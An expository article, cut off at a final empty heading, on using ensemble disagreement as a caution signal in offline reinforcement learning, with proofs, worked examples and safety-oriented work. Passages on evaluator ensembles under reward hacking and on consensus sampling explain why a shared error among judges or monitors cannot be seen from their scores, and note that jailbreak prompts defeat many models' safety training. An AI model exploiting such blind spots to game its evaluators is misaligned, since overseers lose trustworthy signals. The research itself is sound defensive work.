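# Ensemble disagreement as a warning signal for unreliable actions

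## How disagreement becomes a cautious choice

Engineers build ensembles partly to get a warning when an automated decision is based on little evidence. An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task, such as predicting how well a drug dose will work. Disagreement is the spread of the members' outputs for the same input, usually measured by their standard deviation. A cautious system takes an action if the members make similar predictions about it. If the predictions differ widely, the training data probably contained little about that action, and the system can lower its score, discard it or ask a person.

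Ensemble disagreement matters most for systems that learn only from old records, because they cannot try an action to check an estimate. These systems also need a rule for choosing an action based on the spread of estimates, and different rules can lead to different actions from the same estimates.

### Learning from a fixed record

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule or model that picks an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible over a series of decisions. A reward is a number that scores each result. The policy normally learns by trying actions, but in the offline setting it cannot. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) defines the task as learning a better policy from a fixed dataset produced by an earlier, often unknown, decision-maker, with no further contact with the environment. *Offline Reinforcement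 Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where treatment histories are the records, physicians' decisions are the actions, and nobody would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

Each record holds a situation $s$, the action $a$ taken, the reward $r$ that followed and the next situation $s'$. Many methods use these records to train a value model, or critic. Its estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is called a Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 usually makes later rewards count slightly less.

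The records show what followed the old decisions and not what would follow under a new policy, so training has to lean on the value model's own output. For each record, the algorithm computes a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of whichever next action the model currently rates highest. It then nudges $Q(s,a)$ towards the target and moves to another record. Over many passes, rewards that came late in a sequence work their way back into the estimates for early decisions.

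### Why the highest estimate misleads

The maximum causes the problem. The next situation $s'$ comes from the records, but the action $a'$ may be unsupported, meaning that people rarely or never took it in similar situations. The model's estimate for such an action is pure extrapolation. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) calls these actions out-of-distribution and identifies them as the cause of wildly wrong values when an algorithm simply maximises.

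Suppose a record shows a reward of 1. In the next situation, the best recorded action is worth 5, and the model estimates it correctly. Another action, which nobody took there, is worth 3, but the model estimates it at 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, when it should be 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The excess of 2.7 goes into the estimate for this step and adds about 2.4 to the estimate for the step before.

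Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimated one, even when the model's errors aren't biased upward. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 6.5. Less accurate estimates are more likely to be far too high, so maximising tends to favour actions whose values are poorly estimated. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that a learner with access to the real environment corrects such an error by trying the overrated action and seeing a poor result. An offline learner can't correct its estimate this way because it can't try the action.

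The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard method that trains a critic and a policy together. The offline learner was given three kinds of data: the full million-step history of a deliberately noisy agent, the experience of another agent that trained at the same time on the same data, and a million steps from a trained expert. In all three cases it did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The failure on expert data was perhaps the most instructive. The learner soon drifted to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data contains few bad actions, so it gave the learner little evidence that those actions were bad.

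More data of the same sort may not help either. Levine and colleagues reproduce a result from the 2019 work on bootstrapping error, in which a method's score on a simulated running robot rose and then fell sharply as training continued. Enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the fall.

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, but this limits how far it can improve on them. An ensemble allows more freedom in principle, because the policy can depart from the record where the members still agree and is penalized where they disagree.

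### How members come to differ

Identical networks trained identically would agree about everything, so an ensemble needs some randomness to make its members differ. The most common method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Every member has the same design and trains on the whole dataset, but starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different shuffled order. Lakshminarayanan et al. recommend five members by default. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still describes the method this way.

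Random starts suffice, which is a little surprising. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) offers an explanation based on comparing trained networks' predictions. Different starting weights lead to quite different solutions, while snapshots from a single training run cluster around one solution even when their weights have moved a long way.

The more usual choice in statistics is the bootstrap, which gives each member its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the original. When $N$ records are drawn from $N$, any given record is left out with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37% for large $N$, so each member learns from only about 63% of the distinct records. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made performance worse. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) split a value network for Atari games into ten output branches, or heads, each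 with its own value estimates and training targets. They varied how much data the heads shared, found that it made little difference, and so trained every head on all the data. Sharing the lower layers kept the extra running time under 20%, much less than training ten separate networks would add, but it also makes the heads less diverse.

If no reward has ever turned up in an environment, members with different random starts may still all learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places with no data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) therefore adds to each member a second network with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and the first network is trained so that this sum fits the data. Near the data, the first network learns to cancel out the random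 one, but farther away the random network still affects the prediction, and its effect differs from member to member. For linear models with Gaussian noise and suitably perturbed data, the procedure reproduces exact Bayesian inference. The paper was concerned with exploration, but the method is also relevant to caution, because members that have never seen a harmful outcome could all predict "no harm" for an action nobody has taken.

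All these recipes rely on one mechanism. Training fits every member to the same recorded outcomes, so their outputs are similar near those data. Elsewhere, training does not constrain the outputs, and each member extrapolates in a way that depends on what was randomized for it. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pattern in ensembles of value models, which give similar values where data are plentiful and diverse values where they are scarce. It names the computation they require as the drawback. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining networks improved the uncertainty estimates most in regions far from the points.

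### What the spread measures

An outcome can be hard to predict because the model has seen too little data or because the outcome is random, and only the first is a reason to distrust the model. Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. After many flips, half of them heads, an observer can be nearly certain that the chance of heads is 50% and still be unable to predict the next flip, because it is random. Uncertainty about the chance of heads is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data and shrinks with more.

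If each ensemble member predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance of the combined prediction is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$, which represents chance, plus the variance of the $\mu_m$, which is the disagreement. An ordinary value model predicts only an average, so the luck in individual outcomes largely drops out of the comparison between members, and the spread of their Q-values is meant to show only epistemic uncertainty.

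Whether disagreement among ensemble members indicates too little data is in dispute. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) presents the classical argument that members would all converge with unlimited data, so differing predictions suggest a region with too little of it. The paper then shows that this reasoning fails for very large models. In the simplified networks it analyses, whose capacity exceeds the number of data points, the variance among members equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of one member and those of an infinitely wide version of the same model. The variance therefore measures how much extra capacity would change the predictions, which in general has no standard interpretation as uncertainty.

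Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives an ensemble variance of $\alpha^2\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$ for models that fit their training data exactly. A linear model shows where this comes from. Training changes the weights only in directions that occur in the data, and each member keeps its random starting weights in every other direction. The factor $\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert$ is the size of the part of the new input $x_\star$ that lies in those untouched directions, and $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights, which an engineer sets. The spread therefore vanishes on inputs the data cover and grows outside them, which is encouraging for ranking actions by it. But its size also depends on $\alpha$, so a spread of 2 is no reason to expect errors of about 2.

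Young also tightens the definition of epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink with more data only when those data bear on the action in question. The example fits offline learning well. All the training data come from one condition, and a hidden fact determines the outcome in a second condition but leaves no trace in the first. A single observation of the second condition would settle the matter, while even a million more of the first would not help. Similarly, more records of the usual dose may not help predict the effect of a dose nobody gave.

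Ensemble members can also make the same mistake, which disagreement cannot reveal. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports ensembles whose members kept agreeing where errors grew.

### Disagreement about values and about actions

Value disagreement is the spread of the members' estimates for one action. Policy disagreement means the members would choose different actions. An engineer can measure policy disagreement by training several policies and comparing their choices, or by comparing the actions that each value model rates highest.

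Ensemble members can disagree widely about values and still all choose the same action. Suppose five value models rate one action at 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0, and each rates the only alternative exactly one point lower. The value spread is 7.1, which looks alarming, but the members disagree only about how well things will go in general, which doesn't affect the decision. Members can also split three to two over actions that each of them rates within a hundredth of a point of each other, in which case the choice makes almost no difference. Osband and colleagues saw something like this on Atari, where their ten heads agreed at clearly crucial moments and remained diverse at less important ones. A split vote can therefore just as easily mean that the actions are about equally good as that the members don't know which is better, and the value estimates help distinguish these cases.

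### Five rules

The lower bound score is the members' mean estimate minus a multiple of their disagreement. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as $\mu_Q - \beta\,\delta_Q$, where $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism. Pessimism here means choosing actions by a low estimate of their value, so that uncertain actions are less likely to be chosen. Changing the minus sign to a plus would favor uncertain actions, which suits a learner that can experiment. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) note in *Why So Pessimistic?* that offline learning avoids the uncertain paths that exploration seeks out.

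An engineer can apply the penalty when the policy picks an action, or build it into the training targets. *UNIQ* (2026) builds it into the targets, subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from the estimated value of the next situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method, pessimistic Q-learning, which subtracts a penalty for limited data coverage in each update. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the placement matters when they examined the common practice of training all members on one shared pessimistic target. The network generalises each penalty to other situations, sometimes with its sign reversed, so the penalties can add up to a bonus. In 221 of 1,000 simulations of a small artificial problem, the estimates were too optimistic. Giving each member its own target and subtracting the disagreement only at the end removed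 this problem.

A simpler rule is to score each action by the lowest estimate among the members. With two members, this equals the mean minus one standard deviation exactly. Adding members makes the rule more cautious, even if no setting changes. For normally distributed estimates, the lowest of five averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten averages 1.5. Training methods such as SAC-N use the minimum, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises it by treating the members' estimates as a set of possible values and choosing robustly over that set.

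A filter discards every action whose disagreement exceeds a threshold, then picks the remaining action with the highest mean. It ignores how good the discarded actions might have been, and it needs a fallback when no action passes. The threshold is usually set by trial and error. *Offline Robot Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Human Expert Sampling* (Kumar and Kuzovkin, 2022) uses an experimentally tuned threshold during training. When variance exceeds it, the algorithm draws its next examples from human demonstrations.

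Under majority vote, each member votes for the action it rates highest, and the ensemble takes the action with the most votes. Osband and colleagues found that this often scored higher than any single member, and proposed using the split in votes to measure uncertainty where a poorly understood action is dangerous. However, the vote ignores the size of each member's preference, so a member that predicts disaster counts no more than one with a slight preference.

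Deferral means passing the decision to a person or a trusted fallback when disagreement is too high. It is the only one of the five rules that lets the system avoid making the choice itself, but each deferral takes somebody's time.

### One choice, five value models

Suppose five value models score three possible actions as follows. The spread is the standard deviation, dividing by five.

| Action | Estimates | Mean | Spread | Mean minus one spread | Mean minus two spreads | Minimum |
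|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 0.63 | 5.37 | 4.74 | 5 |
| B | 12, 3, 9, 1, 10 | 7 | 4.24 | 2.76 | −1.49 | 1 |
| C | 4.8 from all five | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The plain mean selects B. Subtracting one spread selects A, subtracting two selects C, and the minimum selects A. B scores highest when the multiplier on the spread is below 0.28, A when it is between 0.28 and 1.90, and C when it is above 1.90. A filter with a threshold of 1 removes B and selects A, while a threshold of 0.5 also removes A, leaving C.

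B wins the majority vote because the first, third and fifth models rate it highest, while the second and fourth prefer A. The vote count doesn't show that those two models scored B at 3 and 1. A deferral rule that requires four votes out of five would call a person. So would a rule that does this when the action with the highest mean has a spread above 2. If the system instead chooses by the lower bound score with a multiplier of one, and then checks the spread of its choice, it picks A and doesn't call anyone.

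The choice of C is questionable because all five models rate A higher, and even A's lowest estimate is above C's 4.8. With a multiplier of two, A is rejected only because its estimates vary. Using the minimum can never cause this, because an action that every model rates higher also has the higher minimum. The heavier penalty can be defended on the grounds that five models are a small sample, so A's true value could well be below all five estimates. But C's true value could also be below 4.8, even though the models agree perfectly on that estimate.

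The fifteen numbers don't determine which rule is right. Someone who faces the same choice thousands of times and can absorb losses has a case for B, if the estimates are right on average, but someone treating a single patient probably does not. Choosing a rule and its strength is a value judgement about how much a bad outcome matters, and it also depends on how reliable the spread is. Levine and colleagues argue that caution needs a more reliable spread than exploration does. An explorer needs only that good actions fall within the range it considers possible, whereas an offline learner needs the spread to show how far each estimate can be trusted. If the spread is too wide, the policy learns little beyond the old decisions, and if it is too narrow, the policy goes back to picking overrated actions that nobody has tried.

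## What proofs guarantee and what disagreement cannot show

The lower bound score has a guarantee if its penalty is always at least as large as the estimate's error. The proof for a single decision is short and shows what an ensemble's spread would have to achieve for the guarantee to hold.

### A single decision

Let $q(a)$ be the true value of action $a$ and $\hat q(a)$ its estimate. Suppose there is a penalty $G(a)$ such that $|\hat q(a)-q(a)|\le G(a)$ for every action. The cautious rule picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat q(a)-G(a)$. If $a^*$ is the action that is truly best, then

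$$q(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat q(\hat a)-G(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat q(a^*)-G(a^*)\;\ge\;q(a^*)-2G(a^*).$$

The first inequality holds because no estimate exceeds the truth by more than its penalty. The second holds because $\hat a$ has the highest score, and the third because the estimate for $a^*$ is at most $G(a^*)$ below the truth. The cautious rule therefore loses at most $2G(a^*)$ compared with the best action, however uncertain the other actions are.

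Now let $\tilde a$ be the action with the highest raw estimate. The same steps give

$$q(\tilde a)\;\ge\;\hat q(\tilde a)-G(\tilde a)\;\ge\;\hat q(a^*)-G(\tilde a)\;\ge\;q(a^*)-G(a^*)-G(\tilde a).$$

The loss can now reach $G(a^*)+G(\tilde a)$, which may be huge, because maximising the estimate tends to favour actions with large errors. Suppose the best action is worth 6 and its estimate is accurate to within 0.5. Another action is worth 0 but is estimated at 9, with a possible error of 10. The raw rule picks the second action and loses 6. The cautious rule subtracts the possible error from each estimate, so it scores the first action at 5 or more and the second at −1, and picks the first.

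The guarantee is weak when the data contain few records of the best action, because $2G(a^*)$ is then large. A cautious rule may therefore pass over an excellent treatment that few people have received. If $G$ is the same for every action, the penalty does not change which action is chosen.

Even estimates that are right on average need the penalty, as the earlier example of ten equally good actions showed. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, also account for the number of records. In their one-step problem, each estimate is the average of $N(a)$ recorded rewards, and each reward has random noise with standard deviation 1, so the estimate's error has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N(a)}$. An action with a single record may win only because that record was lucky. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the same data produce the errors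 and decide which action wins.

In this problem, the normal distribution gives a suitable $G$. With ten actions, $G(a)=3.46/\sqrt{N(a)}$ bounds all ten errors at once with probability at least 95%. An action with 100 records gets a penalty of 0.35, and an action with one record gets 3.46. If the best action has 100 records, the cautious rule loses at most 0.69, even if the other nine have one record each.

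### A sequence of decisions

When a problem has many steps, the proof also has to control the errors that carry over from later estimates to earlier ones. Jin and colleagues consider problems with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step $h$, it uses the data to estimate the expected reward of each action plus the value it has already assigned to the next situation. It subtracts a penalty $G_h(s,a)$, limits the result to the range of total rewards still possible, and picks the action with the highest score.

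Write $T_h(s,a)$ for the true expected reward plus the assigned next value, and $\hat T_h(s,a)$ for the estimate of that sum. The penalty is a valid uncertainty measure, or "uncertainty quantifier", if

$$|\hat T_h(s,a)-T_h(s,a)|\le G_h(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,\ a \text{ and } h$$

with a probability of at least $1-\xi$ over the random collection of the data, where $\xi$ is a small number that the designer chooses. This is a demanding definition. The penalty must cover the errors in every situation, for every action and at every step, all at once, including actions that appear nowhere in the data. It must also cover their size. A score that merely ranks actions from most to least doubtful does not qualify.

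When the penalty is valid and its inequality holds, the theorem bounds the learned policy's loss against the best policy $\pi^*$, starting from any situation:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[G_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

This is the one-step result summed over the situations the best policy would encounter and the actions it would take. The proof splits the loss into three parts. The first comes from overestimates along the learned policy's path, which a valid penalty eliminates. The second comes from underestimates along the best policy's path and is at most $2G_h$ per step, half from the estimation error and half from the penalty. The third would come from not picking the highest-scoring action, but it adds nothing because the algorithm always picks that action.

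The bound does not depend on how well the data cover actions that the best policy never takes. The learned policy can therefore outperform the people who made the recorded decisions, even if they mostly chose poor actions, provided they also tried the good ones often enough. The theorem also does not require the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

For one class of problems, Jin and colleagues construct a penalty and prove it valid. In these linear problems, expected rewards and the probabilities of next situations are linear functions of $d$ known features. When the features simply list every pair of situation and action, the penalty becomes

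$$G_h(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}},$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ counts the records of that pair at step $h$, and the multiplier $\beta$ grows with $d$, with $H$ and, slowly, with the amount of data. If the records cover the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so halving it takes about four times as much data. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better on every problem of this kind. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best path. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\beta$.

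Given the recorded situation and action, the reward and next situation in the data must still follow the same probabilities that will apply when the new policy is used. This condition would fail if physicians chose treatments partly by how ill patients looked and never wrote this down. If sicker-looking patients got the aggressive treatment more often, the records would make it look worse than it is, and no penalty for small samples would correct that.

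### Why an ordinary neural ensemble lacks the proof

The general theorem allows any penalty that has been proved valid. For linear problems, that proof uses an exact formula for how tightly the data constrain the model's weights. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that provable uncertainty estimates typically require either a finite list of situations and actions or linear rewards and dynamics, and that guarantees for deep networks are more limited.

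The spread of networks with different random starts has no comparable formula to support it. Young's analysis showed that its size depends partly on the scale of the starting weights, which is unrelated to the size of the errors. A larger multiplier would not always fix this, because where all members agree on a wrong value, the spread is zero and stays zero under any multiplier. The spread therefore cannot be a valid measure in general. It could be valid for a particular problem, but showing that would take a proof or test specific to that problem.

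Some neural ensembles have a guarantee. *VIPeR* (Nguyen-Tang, 2023) makes several copies of the recorded data, adds specially designed random noise to the rewards in each, and trains one network on each copy. The policy acts on the lowest of the networks' estimates. This method is provably efficient for a general class of sequential problems. It also chooses actions in constant time, whereas methods that calculate explicit confidence bounds need time that grows at least with the square of the number of recorded episodes. The theorem covers networks trained with this noise and does not carry over to five networks that differ only in their random starts and data order.

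### When unanimity is proof

Agreement can support a guarantee without any penalty. If at least one member of an ensemble is right and all members give the same verdict, that verdict is right, because the correct member gave it too. This logic is trivial, but it is difficult to find a reason to believe that one member is right.

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that translates questions into database queries. The system considers every translation rule in a given family that fits the training data. It answers only if all these rules give the same output, and otherwise returns "don't know". If the true rule is in the family, it fits the data, so any unanimous answer must be correct. For example, the translations of "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa" are enough to determine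 that of "area of Ohio", because adding the first to the third and subtracting the second leaves only one possibility. No system that must always be right could answer more questions, since any other question has at least two answers that fit the data.

There may be infinitely many such rules, but the system compares only two. Once fractional rules are allowed, the candidates form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two candidates is also a candidate, and their outputs are linear. So if any two candidates differ on a question, a suitably random pair will differ on it with probability 1. On GeoQuery, a standard collection of geography questions, the system made no errors when it answered, even though the data violated its assumptions. It recovered 70% of the elements of the queries and 59% of the complete queries.

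A neural ensemble, like this system, consists of a few models fitted to the same data, but it differs in two ways. First, the network's design and training may be unable to produce the true value function. Second, five trained networks do not represent all the networks that fit the data the way two random points represent a convex set of linear rules, because all five come from one training procedure, which may reach only certain kinds of solution.

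The argument also has a probabilistic form, which needs only some members to be safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm for combining $k$ generative models when $s$ of them are safe but it is not known which. The algorithm draws a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model and computes each model's probability of producing it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections in a row, it gives no answer.

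Suppose one of five models gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, and the other four each give it 0.0001. With $s=3$, the algorithm accepts this answer about once in every thousand times it comes up. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, under any definition of "unsafe". However, the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. The chance of this is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ measures how much the models' probabilities overlap. With $R=10$, the algorithm gives no answer 3% of the time if the overlap is 0.3, but 90% of the time if it is 0.01, and even harmless language models may overlap very little. The guarantee is also worthless if every model is unsafe on the same request. Kalai and colleagues point out that some prompts already defeat the safety training of many models, regardless of who trained them.

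### The worst case over plausible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies a worst-case rule to models of the whole environment. Its idealised agent learns while acting and can ask a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy. The agent starts with a countable set of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

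At every step, the agent ranks the world models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones, adding models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold $p$, say 95%. It then looks for the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This resembles scoring an action by the lowest estimate in an ensemble, except that the agent considers only the most probable models. If any model it kept predicts that a policy will lead to disaster, that policy scores badly, however well it does in the others.

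Pessimism alone would limit the agent to what it already knows, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. It samples one world model and one model of the mentor in proportion to their probabilities, then calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's best worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that best worst-case value is zero.

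Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, while the chance that the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

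The safety theorem applies to any event $E$ that has never happened and that a computer could detect within certain limits of time and memory. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause $E$, even if nobody tells it what $E$ is.

The proof uses a world model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Evidence gathered before $E$ cannot distinguish this disaster model from the true model, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction $k$ of the true model's. If $p$ is close enough to 1, the agent always considers the disaster model, so any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either prefers an action with a positive worst-case value or asks the mentor.

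The true model's own probability could fall through bad luck, which would take the disaster model down with it. But the chance that it ever drops to $1/m$ of its starting value $w$ is at most $1/m$. Putting these together, the agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{1-p}{k\,w}.$$

If the true model starts with probability $w=1\%$ and the disaster model with 0.1%, a 99% guarantee needs $p=99.999\%$. In a realistically large set of models, $w$ would be far smaller than 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over.

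The results rest on strong assumptions. The agent's set of world models must contain both the true world and its disaster version, and its set of mentor models must contain the mentor's actual policy. Observed rewards must always be above some positive minimum, so that worst-case values of zero eventually stop occurring. The calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple, and the performance results don't limit how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Protection from a catastrophe also requires a mentor who won't cause it. The theorem covers every kind of unprecedented event that meets its conditions, so the agent also avoids being the first to cause a good one.

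*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a related method for a learner that imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models disagree about the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions. The learner still has to consider enough models to include a correct one. This assumption is milder in principle for imitation, since a correct model only has to describe the demonstrator and not the whole world, but each additional model requires more computation.

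### Five models that agree on a wrong value

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the untried disaster because its set of models always includes one that predicts it. Training five networks on the same records does not guarantee that any of them will. In the earlier example, where five value models scored actions A, B and C, all five could also give a score of 9 to a fourth action, D, whose true value is 0.

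D has a mean of 9 and a spread of 0, so its minimum and its lower bound score are also 9, whatever the multiplier. The plain mean, the lower bound score, the minimum and the filter all select it. The vote splits only because the estimates for B vary so widely. Two models rate B above D, two rate it below D, and one rates them equally. A deferral rule that requires four votes out of five would therefore call a person, but for a reason unrelated to the error in D. If a filter first removes B for its large spread, D gets all five votes and the system doesn't call anyone.

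All the models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose a drug's benefit is 1.5 times the dose over the recorded doses, which run from one to four, and each of five models fits a straight line to these data. Two recorded doses are enough to fix a line, so all five models predict exactly 9 at a dose of six, whatever their starting weights. If the drug is so toxic at that dose that its net benefit is 0, they are all wrong by 9. Neural networks are more flexible and would probably disagree somewhat, but their shared design, training method and dataset can each bias them in the same direction.

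Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate this kind of error from the kind that disagreement reveals. They analyse models that score the answers of language models, but the algebra also applies to value models. Write member $j$'s score for an action as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the true value, $c$ is an error that all $J$ members share, and $u_j$ is the member's individual error. These errors vary from action to action. Assume that they average zero over the actions under consideration, that they are independent of each other, and that every $u_j$ has the same variance.

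The error of the mean score is $c+\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the individual errors. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Averaging shrinks the individual part and leaves the shared part alone. For disagreement, take each member's distance from the mean score. Both $q$ and $c$ cancel, which leaves $u_j-\bar u$. The average squared distance, which is the square of the spread, therefore has the expected value

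$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The formula for expected disagreement does not include the shared error $c$, only the individual errors $u$. With five members, suppose $\mathrm{Var}(c)=4$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=0.1$. The error of the mean has a variance of 4.02, but the expected disagreement is only 0.08. If instead $\mathrm{Var}(c)=0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=4$, the error variance falls to 0.8 while the expected disagreement rises to 3.2. The second ensemble has forty times the expected disagreement but about one fifth of the error variance. Within one ensemble, disagreement may still be a useful warning if shared and individual errors tend to grow together, for instance as actions get further from the data, but whether they do is an empirical question.

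Members can also differ by a constant, as when one model's estimates for every action in a situation are higher than the others' by the same amount. These constants increase disagreement without changing which action has the highest mean, so Afrin and Shihab treat them separately.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared error

A cleverer statistic than the standard deviation might seem able to detect the shared error, but Afrin and Shihab prove that none can if it uses the scores alone. Take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the actions. Imagine a second world in which the true value of each action is $q+h$ and the shared error is $c-h$. Each member's score there is

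$$(q+h)+(c-h)+u_j = q+c+u_j,$$

exactly as before. Every quantity that anyone could compute from the scores is the same in both worlds, although the true values differ. So nothing computed from the scores can tell the worlds apart.

In the example, the twenty estimates would be the same whether D was worth 9 or 0. (Keeping the average error at zero may require shifting all the true values by the same constant, which does not affect which action is chosen.) Adding more members would not help, because their scores would also be consistent with both values.

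Detecting the shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as observed outcomes, or an assumption about the form of the error. Outside evidence has its own errors. Suppose engineers check the scores against a separate measure of quality whose random error has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of the members' errors. The members then appear to share an extra error of variance $\tau^2$, which is indistinguishable from a real shared error, while their disagreement stays the same. Engineers can remove this extra variance by using two measures. They compute each member's apparent error against both and take the covariance between the two sets of results, in which the measures' own errors cancel on average. This works only if the two measures' errors are independent of each other, which is more plausible for an exact test and a learned judge than for two similar language models.

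An offline learner is badly placed to get such evidence, because its records can reveal shared errors only for actions that people took.

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses two value models to rank possible next actions for learners that can still interact with the environment. It drops the lower-ranked actions only when the gap in scores is large compared with the uncertainty. Because disagreement between the two models "cannot represent a fluctuation shared by both selector critics", the method adds a fixed floor to the uncertainty and checks it on separate data. In a controlled test, a floor of 0.05 passed all 12 checks on extreme errors and all 260 checks on the error distribution, including cases with a common random error.

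A floor sensibly makes the system slower to commit when two models agree. But it would not lower D's rank, because subtracting the same amount from every action's score leaves the ranking unchanged. It also covers only random fluctuation around the average score, and Zou and colleagues' analysis treats persistent bias as a separate term. In the offline setting, a floor checked on recorded actions might be much too low for unsupported ones.

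The number of records can also serve as a warning. For a finite list of situations and actions, Jin and colleagues' penalty depends on this count, so it is largest for an action with no records, even if five value models agree about it. However, a plain count treats every unrecorded action as equally doubtful, including one that differs only slightly from a common action. Any method that generalises between similar actions needs an assumption about how similar their values are, and that assumption can be wrong for every ensemble member at once.

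### How many members an ensemble is worth

If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $r$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)r}{J}.$$

An ensemble of $n$ members with independent errors would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective ensemble size,

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}.$$

Five members with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ count as $5/3$, or about 1.67, independent members. Adding more members never raises the effective size above $1/r$, which is 2 here.

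| Members | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

In the model with shared and individual errors, the correlation $r$ is the shared part's fraction of the total variance, $\mathrm{Var}(c)/(\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u))$. Making members more diverse without making each one less accurate lowers $r$, which can help far more than adding members of the same kind. With ten members, cutting $r$ from 0.5 to 0.1 nearly triples the effective size, while going from ten members to a hundred at $r = 0.5$ raises it by only 9%.

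Engineers cannot determine $r$ from the scores alone. Models may give similar scores because they accurately track the same true values or because they share an error. Only the correlation between errors matters here, and measuring it requires the outside evidence that identifies $c$.

### Selection makes the error worse

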